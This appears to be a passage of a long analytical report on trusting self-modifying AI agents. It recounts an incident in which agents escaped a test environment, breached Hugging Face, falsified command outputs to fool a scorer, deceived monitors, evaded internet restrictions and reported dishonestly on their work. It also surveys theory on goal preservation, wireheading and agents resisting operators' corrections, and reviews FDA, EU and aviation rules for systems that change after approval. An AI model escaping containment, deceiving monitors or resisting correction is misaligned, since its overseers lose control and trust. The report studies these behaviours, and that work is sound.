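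METR couldn't run such experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI has reported that giving models the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut their tendency to break into surrounding systems in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is good news for customers and shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. It doesn't settle what the agents' goals were, since an agent whose only goal is a high score might also obey stricter instructions if it expected to lose marks for breaking them.

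METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had urged companies in July to establish the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

### Evidence that the agents could alter

The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had made a command appear to have produced a different result. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human investigators. But anyone investigating an agent relies on records like these.

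The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out deception in its work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that the report notes any removals important to their conclusions. The evidence for the sequence of events is still strong, because message logs, individual records and Hugging Face's own findings support it, but the evidence about motives is weaker.

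Agents on the board could not be sure who had sent a message, because any of them could post under another's name. At least 19 began using digital signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature showed who had sent a message, but it did not give the sender authority to direct an attack.

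### Who stopped relying on what

OpenAI's decisions are the clearest evidence of lost trust, although it may also have acted to protect its reputation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. In September another agent got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training. By then OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity more broadly, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

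Unlike those pauses, which were about whether OpenAI could contain its agents, its decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was about how the model itself behaved. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

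OpenAI also gave outsiders a larger role. According to Singh, METR and Redwood Research said in October they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. This supports the case for outside checks and is a reason to be cautious about the stronger barriers OpenAI relied on when it resumed training.

### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

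OpenAI took up this idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

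The argument has to cover the training of the model's behaviour, the barriers around it and the monitoring of what it does. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how OpenAI would review it:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
2. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
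3. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
4. If a new discovery undermines the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The site that published this report had also reported, on 23 September, that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess models during training and development.

A safety case with several layers can justify more confidence than isolation alone, because harm then occurs only if agents attempt it and both the barriers and the monitoring fail. If each of these had a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of harm would be one in 1,000. But agents capable enough to get past the barriers may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If monitoring failed half the time in those cases, the chance of harm would rise to one in 200. The July agents worked on getting past the barriers and deceiving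 the monitor at the same time, so the monitor's failure rate in a safety case can't be based on tests of agents that never escaped.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, but people also have to act on an alert, and in June they let the test continue. The automatic pause addresses part of this weakness, but it would not help if someone responded in time and wrongly dismissed the alert.

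A rule about pausing might not have prevented the breach by itself either. OpenAI paused some tests after the crash in early July, then restarted them once it had fixed the known weakness. A safety case that covered only barriers could have passed at that point. A better one would have required OpenAI to explain why its agents had taken over the service and why they wouldn't try again. Explaining that requires knowing the agents' goals, which can be only partly established by testing their behaviour.

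By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape its test environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI now holds that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. The company is describing its own practice, and the leaders who can veto its training runs are its employees, but the guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the argument.

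A company that pauses alone may also lose ground to its competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint safety standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

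## Agents that can rewrite their own goals, in theory

After the Hugging Face breach, investigators couldn't tell whether OpenAI's agents had changed their goals, because they had only the agents' actions and written reasoning as evidence. Theorists avoid this problem by choosing the goal themselves. They write it as a mathematical function, suppose the agent can replace it, and work out whether the agent would.

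Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost every self-improving system will protect its goals from modification. An agent judges each action by how well it serves the agent's present goal. Adopting a different goal would probably lead it to do less for the present one, so it would judge the change to be a bad action. Omohundro (2009) gave the example in *AGI-08 Talk* of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them, which would make it work against what it had wanted before.

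If Omohundro is right, the agent's own reasoning gives a truster a kind of goal-selection guarantee without a monitor. He doubted that barriers would be enough, because he expected a capable agent with a reason to rewrite itself to treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it could not do itself. OpenAI's agents treated their closed test environment similarly, although they weren't trying to rewrite themselves.

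Omohundro allowed for three exceptions:

- The goal refers to itself, such as a goal of maximising the time during which the agent's stored goal has the value zero.
- The goal takes up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- The agent gains by showing others that its goal has changed. It might add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, so that others leave it alone.

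Omohundro considered these cases odd. The third seems less odd when other people or machines are deciding whether to rely on the agent. He later suggested in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that criminal systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their goals to avoid imprisonment.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their agent has a utility function u, which scores each step from 0 to 1, and a program that picks its actions. At each step it acts on the world and can also replace its program or its utility function. It tries to maximise

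E[ u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … ],

where E means the expected value, hₖ is everything that has happened up to k steps from now, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

An agent that can change itself could calculate this in several ways, depending on which utility function it uses for u and which program it expects to be running later. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

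- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will hold by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts the future as if its present program would go on choosing its actions.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its modified program will choose its actions.

Suppose a rover expects to collect 8 of the 10 rock samples at a site, and its present goal scores one point per sample. It could instead adopt a goal that scores 10 points for doing nothing. Leaving out discounting, the three kinds of agent would value the two options like this:

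| Agent | Keep the goal | Adopt the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic rover switches because it will score 10 by its new goal, even though it will collect no samples. The realistic rover also foresees that it would collect nothing, but it scores this by its present goal, so the switch is worth 0. The ignorant rover predicts that it would go on collecting samples after the switch, so it sees no difference between the options and might switch by accident.

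Everitt and colleagues prove that any hedonistic agent's best option is to adopt a utility function that gives the maximum score to everything. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever. After that, its only reason to act is to stop anyone from changing its utility back, and in the worst case it could be hard to shut down. They warn that agents built to maximise their score at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have a similar incentive. Ignorant agents typically result when designers assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself.

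Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to the realistic agent. To rely on the argument, a truster has to know how the agent values its future as well as what its goal is.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns an agent whose first program is optimal by the realistic calculation. Write Q₁(h, a) for the expected value of taking action a after history h, measured by the agent's original utility function. Then at every step t, whatever the agent has observed,

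Q₁(h, action chosen by program t) = Q₁(h, action chosen by program 1).

The agent's next action is as good for its original goal as the action its first program would have chosen, no matter how often the agent has rewritten itself. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

The proof is an invariance argument, like the one showing that a survey drone stays out of a military range. Suppose the rover's current program is optimal, and the rover is considering a new one that would do worse after some possible observation. For example, the new program might collect five fewer samples in a dust storm that has a 1% chance of happening, which the rover calculates as an average loss of 0.05 samples. A perfect maximiser rejects any loss, however small, so its next program will also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

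Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal agent would not change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes, which is much more useful to a truster, who can't choose which optimal agent they get.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the agent is a perfect maximiser and knows which of its actions would modify it, and how. It also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. If an operator drove the rover by hand to a place it would never have gone on its own, the rover might behave badly there.

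The theorem also doesn't cover the evidence the agent receives. A realistic chess agent wouldn't set its own utility to 1, but it might alter the chess program to report wins it hadn't earned. In a similar example from Omohundro, a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in its register of wins can simply change the number. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world instead.

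The most important assumption for trust is that nothing outside the agent responds to the modification itself. But people and machines that can inspect an agent's goal do respond to it. Suppose a charging station serves only rovers whose goals include leaving four samples at each site for others. A rover without this term can't recharge and collects 3 samples, while one that adds it collects 6. Collecting 6 is better than collecting 3 by the rover's present goal, so a realistic rover changes its goal.

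This could suit the station's owner. If the change is real, the rover now values leaving four samples and will still do so when it no longer needs to recharge. But when others can read an agent's goal, as they can with the goals the Naval Research Laboratory's robots store, the agent can have a reason to change it. A truster who rewards agents for having certain goals can't also rely on the theorem as assurance that those goals will stay fixed.

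### Small errors that grow

No real agent is a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that come close, and found that they can lose almost everything. Their imperfect agent makes choices that are worse than the best available by at most ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss compared with the original program can be as large as

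min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term comes from discounting. The agent accepts a change as long as the discounted loss is smaller than ε, and a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The further away a loss is, the larger it can be and still be accepted. The second term is the highest score any agent could get, so a loss of that size is total failure.

For example, if γ is 0.99, the maximum score is 100, and an agent with an ε of 0.1 starts within 0.1% of the maximum. The limit on its loss grows to about 0.27 by step 100 and about 15 by step 500, and from step 689 the agent can lose everything. With a γ of 0.9 and the same initial error of 0.1% of the maximum, it can lose everything from step 67.

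The agent never gives up more than ε by its own discounted calculation, but the discounting is a problem for a truster who cares about step 689 as much as about step 1. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may include discounting only because the long-term future is too hard to calculate, in which case the agent's calculation doesn't reflect what the designers want.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.001, that is at most 0.2 out of 100. The limit doesn't grow, because the agent won't make a change that scores worse under its slightly wrong utility function.

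The growing loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly. In their model, the agent can make any change at any time, and people have no way to correct it. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem can't serve as one for a nearly perfect agent that runs for a long time. It might still be useful for short runs. If a truster restored the first rover's original program every 100 steps, the limit on its loss in this model would seem to stay low.

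Neither result predicts how often language-model agents drift from their goals in tests, because those agents don't choose actions by maximising a known utility function.

### Why a successor's proofs are not enough

A realistic agent needs to predict what its modified self would do, which is often impossible. If a rover designs a successor that is better at planning, it can't work out every plan the successor will make, or it wouldn't need the successor. Similarly, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* argues that a system will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, even when the others are its copies. So the system needs general grounds for trusting the others.

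One such ground would be that the successor acts only when it has proved that its action is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to design agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves in design and goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. The simplest design runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

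Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only when it can also prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". For example, T can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it would then also prove that 0 = 1.

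The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". It can also confirm that it has proved ψ, so it proves φ.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with the supposition, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
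4. T can confirm that it has proved ψ, which gives □ψ, and from step 2 it follows that φ.

Suppose rover A is deciding whether to build rover B. Both use T, and each acts only after proving that the action is safe.

1. A knows B's program, so A can prove that if B takes an action b, then □safe(b).
2. A needs to prove that if B takes b, then b is safe.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs □safe(b) → safe(b) for every action that B might take.
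4. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this for a particular b only if it can already prove that b is safe.

A would therefore have to check B's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a better planner. This is strange because A already acts on proofs in T and has no evidence that B's proofs are any worse than its own. But A can't prove in T that proofs in T are reliable.

### Ways round the theorem and what they cost

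A rover can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. If the successor uses T, the rover can use a stronger system, made by adding to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true, to prove that the successor is safe. The rover's designers could add ten such assumptions, each about the system built so far, but each successor would have one fewer than its predecessor, and the tenth couldn't approve another like itself. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its predecessor, although the aim of self-improvement is usually the opposite.

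Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each allows an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. The constructions solve the problem for agents built to fit them, but don't help an agent that wants to approve some other successor.

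Weaver also considers letting the successor think but not act. Rover B would search for proofs, and rover A would check each one before acting on it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so A could still benefit from B's ability. Similarly, an agent that modifies itself could be allowed to rewrite only some of its code. For example, it might improve its search for plans but not change the part that checks them. The airline agent's verifier and monitor have a similar relationship to its language model.

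However, the protected part can never improve, even if it contains a mistake. A successor that can only advise is also no use where the original agent can't go.

Others have changed the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid this. Any such logic must drop an assumption used to prove Löb's theorem, such as the assumption that the agent can confirm everything it has proved, so it describes an agent with less insight into its own reasoning.

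An agent could instead check each proposed modification with a separate program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the limits of such checks, which are related to Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. For example, a modification could run the checker on itself, then misbehave if the checker approves it and behave well if the checker rejects it, so the checker would be wrong either way. A checker can still be safe if it rejects every modification it can't decide on, but it will then reject some good ones.

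All of these difficulties affect agents that insist on proof. People rely on arithmetic without proof that it is consistent, and an agent could similarly accept a successor on good evidence. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. This removes the obstacle for such agents, but it doesn't show that they would trust their successors or that their trust would be justified.

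### Agents that endorse their later selves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up this question with a definition of trust that doesn't involve proof. One agent trusts another if, given a particular set of possible modifications, it would not prefer to make any of them to the other agent. By the same definition, a person trusts an AI system if she wouldn't want to change it, and the system trusts her if it wouldn't want to interfere with her decisions, including a decision to modify it.

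This differs from Lee and See's definition, in which trust is an attitude about whether an agent will help. An operator might expect her drone to complete its survey and still want to modify it to fly faster. She might also expect a drone to fail but leave it alone because every available change would make it worse. If an agent approves of its successor in this sense, that means only that the agent can't see a better option.

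Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Under more common theories, an agent that threatens to retaliate against attackers benefits as long as they believe it, but after an attack, retaliating would only harm it further. It would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that retaliates, which is Omohundro's third exception. An updateless agent has no need to change, because it would retaliate anyway if committing to it had been worthwhile.

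However, the original version of this theory picks each response separately, so it can miss the best combination. Suppose an agent must choose a green or a red button, then loses its memory of the choice and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being green, green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p). It will pick red whenever p is below one third, and could end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent like this would benefit from rewriting itself to choose both responses together.

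Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that plans its responses to every situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the results depend only on the behaviour the plan produces. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision never has to trust a later decision. No powerful agent could plan for every situation in advance anyway.

They reach the same conclusion for the agent that picks each response separately, but need stronger assumptions:

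- Each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't cause further modifications.
- The agent's choices don't conflict in the way they do with the buttons.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will make later choices, though not which actions it will choose.
- It can estimate the value of a later choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be.

They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

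This agent trusts its later self because of how that later self will reason, which is the kind of trust Löb's theorem prevented. But the first assumption rules out most of what people worry about, such as an agent that replaces its whole program. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax this assumption, but not completely for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as preliminary sketches and say that such results are far from offering significant practical advice.

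### When the truster wants to change the goal

Everitt and colleagues note that safety against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad, since the agent will keep it. They also expect a realistic agent to resist people who try to correct it.

Suppose the rover's operator wanted ten different kinds of rock, but the goal she gave it counts any rock. If she corrects the goal, the rover will spend time looking for rare rocks and collect only 5 samples instead of 8. Under its present goal, the correction means 3 fewer samples, so the rover would give up as many as 2 to prevent it. The same reasoning that stopped it from adopting the do-nothing goal now leads it to resist its operator's correction.

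Whether a fixed goal is better depends on how often designers specify the right goal and how well operators correct it. In a hypothetical example, designers specify the right goal 90% of the time. If the goal can never change, it stays wrong in the other 10% of cases. If operators can change it, and they fix 80% of the wrong goals but spoil 1% of the right ones, the goal ends up right about 97% of the time. If they still fixed 80% of the wrong goals, correction would do harm only if they spoiled more than about 9% of the right ones.

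Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that learn their goals from people. If learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop learning, because any new goal would score worse under its present one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more broadly from this line of work that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goal as part of the environment it can shape. If their ability to override the agent interferes with its goal, the agent has a reason to weaken that ability.

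*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to change an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. In its model, each action comes in two versions, one that lets people update the agent's goal and one that prevents it. If an agent with the original goal would take the preventing version of an action 70% of the time and the accepting version 10% of the time, an agent with the transformed goal takes the accepting version 80% of the time. Otherwise, it behaves as it would under the original goal until an update arrives. For example, a rover with a transformed rock-collecting goal would collect rocks as usual and let its operator correct it.

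The proof requires that the original goal place no intrinsic value on its own survival. The world must also respond to both goals in the same way, apart from the chance that the goal survives. Trusters might break the second condition, for example by giving more freedom to a rover that accepts corrections than to one that doesn't. That would probably be a sensible policy, but the theorem wouldn't cover the rover's behaviour under it. A rover that accepts updates to its goal also depends on whoever can send them, so the operator would need to stop attackers from sending them.

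An agent can also accept an update without learning much from it. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent that can change how it learns may keep performing well in the short term while making later corrections less effective. For example, the rover might change its learning rule to give more weight to its past successes. It would still collect samples and accept its operator's corrections, but each correction would change its behaviour less than the one before. To notice this, the operator would have to test both whether the rover accepts a correction and how it behaves afterwards.

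## Rules for approving systems that change after approval

When a regulator approves a medical device or aircraft equipment, it has evidence about one version. If the manufacturer later changes the software, patients and passengers rely on a version the regulator never examined. Requiring a new application for every change would avoid this, but it would be slow and might discourage manufacturers from fixing faults.

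US rules for medical devices and the EU's AI Act let regulators or providers decide on some changes in advance, as long as the product keeps its purpose. European aviation guidance is stricter, and says software should stop learning before approval. All these rules mainly cover changes that a manufacturer makes, so they are a poor fit for agents that take new goals from users or choose their own.

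### Approving the changes along with the device

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. This works for a hip implant, but less well for software that its manufacturer could improve every few months with new data.

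In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

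1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance the device must reach afterwards. It also states whether the software will make the change automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks fixed in advance and release the update to users.
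3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but the law requires that every change in a plan keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action, including seizure of its devices.

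A plan has the same if-then form as a proof about a survey drone. If a new version passes the tests in the protocol, the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective enough to use. The FDA no longer has to judge each version, but it must be right that the tests distinguish good versions from bad ones.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the version before it. Suppose a tool catches 95% of the cases it should, and the manufacturer may release any version that does at most one percentage point worse than the last. After ten updates, the tool could be catching only 85%. If every version also has to come within one point of the original, the rate can't fall below 94%.

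A version that is too weak can also pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The FDA expects manufacturers to record a failed test and hold back the change, but they can test again if they find that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A manufacturer that wants to release an update has an incentive to reach that conclusion.

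### A feeding-tube checker that may not look for collapsed lungs

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube that enters a lung instead of the stomach can seriously harm a patient, so the software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue.

In an FDA example, a plan allows the manufacturer of X-ray software to retrain it to catch more misplaced tubes and to extend it to more kinds of X-ray machine. The example has no figures, but suppose the plan sets a target of catching 95% of misplaced tubes, up from 90%. The manufacturer collects new images, retrains the software and tests it on images not used in training. If the new version reaches 95% and works equally well with the new machines, the manufacturer can update the label, record the change and release the software.

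The manufacturer then uses the same images to train the software to detect pneumothorax, in which air around a lung can make the lung collapse. The software detects pneumothorax as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer still needs new approval because the plan didn't include this change.

This seems right, because equal accuracy doesn't mean equal risk. Missing a pneumothorax may do more harm than missing a misplaced tube, or less, and nobody has assessed which. The new function could also interfere with the old one, because each X-ray that the software flags for pneumothorax pushes others down the queue, possibly including one with a misplaced tube.

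A change can need fresh approval even if the purpose stays the same. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as it had planned, but defines the correct answers by a different standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer would have to apply again because it didn't follow the protocol.

The FDA also describes a patient monitor that detects when someone's condition becomes unstable. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it starts, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer needs new approval if it wants to advertise this ability, so in this example the new application results from the claim it wants to make rather than from the change in the software.

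Manufacturers have begun to use these plans for real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The updated version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than its predecessor in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the final test.

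### Few plans, and little public detail

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found such plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They describe the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and think manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

Other researchers have counted more plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 plans among the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Together with the 28 from 2024, those 22 make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers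 must have used different definitions or records. Inconsistent records are part of the problem, since the FDA's database and its device summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Even on the highest of these figures, more than four in five devices have no plan.

Public information about the plans is also incomplete. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, only 72% of the plans that Dabek and colleagues studied reported all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The public summaries of the radiology devices left out how manufacturers would continuously monitor performance and what drop would trigger retraining.

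The FDA recommends that a device's label mention its plan, so a radiologist may know that the software can change. But without the missing details, she can't judge how quickly the manufacturer would notice if the software became less accurate at her hospital. She therefore has to trust the FDA's review of the plan, much as the drone operator trusts the aviation authority that certified her drone.

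### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider does this check itself.

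Two definitions in Article 3 determine when the provider has to repeat it. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that is

unplanned in the first assessment, and (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose).

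*Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

Suppose a provider sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The provider's first assessment describes how the software will adjust its rankings each month as employers report which workers stayed. Those adjustments don't require a new assessment. If the provider later markets the software for choosing which workers to dismiss, it has changed the intended purpose and has to assess the software again.

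Article 3 could be read as exempting a change of purpose that the provider had planned. The European Commission's *Recital 128* has no such exemption and treats any system whose intended purpose changes as a new one. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but don't impose duties, so a provider might still claim the exemption. Naming both hiring and dismissal as purposes from the start would be simpler. The provider would then have to assess both, but the more purposes it names, the less the rule restricts it later.

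These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. So nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret "substantial".

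The EU may also introduce change plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that an update to an AI device can require a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell software that doesn't change. The reform would let them submit plans like those in the US. However, a plan can include only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and changes to the most innovative devices are often impossible to foresee. Rules that list when an agent may change its goal have the same weakness.

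### Aircraft software that stops learning before approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts machine learning more readily than it accepts models that keep learning in flight. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). It deals with models that finish learning before approval and do not change in service. Engineers can retrain a model on the ground with data collected in flight, but the new version needs approval as a design change.

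A frozen model makes test results easier to interpret, because the version in flight is the one that engineers tested. But it can't adapt to new conditions until someone retrains it and gets the new version approved.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In late 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. They cover models that learn from labelled data (supervised learning) or unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

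The industry is also writing a standard for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee said in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators, that it expected to publish the standard in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.

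Like EASA's guidance, the draft standard concentrates on models trained in advance. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee planned a separate report on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train agents that choose a series of actions, so agents may be among the last systems to get a full standard.

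Runtime assurance, the approach behind the F-16's ground-collision avoidance, might eventually let regulators accept controllers that keep learning in flight. They could approve a fixed safeguard and let the controller it monitors change.

### Whose purpose has to stay the same

The US and EU rules broadly require fresh approval if a product's purpose changes. A product can change how it serves its existing purpose without fresh approval, but only if the manufacturer planned the change or it is too minor to affect safety or compliance. Aviation guidance fits this pattern less well because it requires approval for a new version of a model even if the model only gets better at the same task.

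"Purpose" in these rules means the manufacturer's purpose, which is a bigger difficulty for autonomous agents. The survey drone that flew off to photograph a fire changed its goal, but its intended purpose stayed the same because its maker's instructions and sales material still describe a survey drone. The maker hasn't modified the drone either. A regulator could treat the flight as a malfunction and demand a correction, but the rules on changes of purpose wouldn't have required anyone to seek approval beforehand.

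Freezing the software wouldn't prevent this. The Naval Research Laboratory's robots can switch goals without a change to their program, and the language-model agents in the trading tests drifted without retraining.

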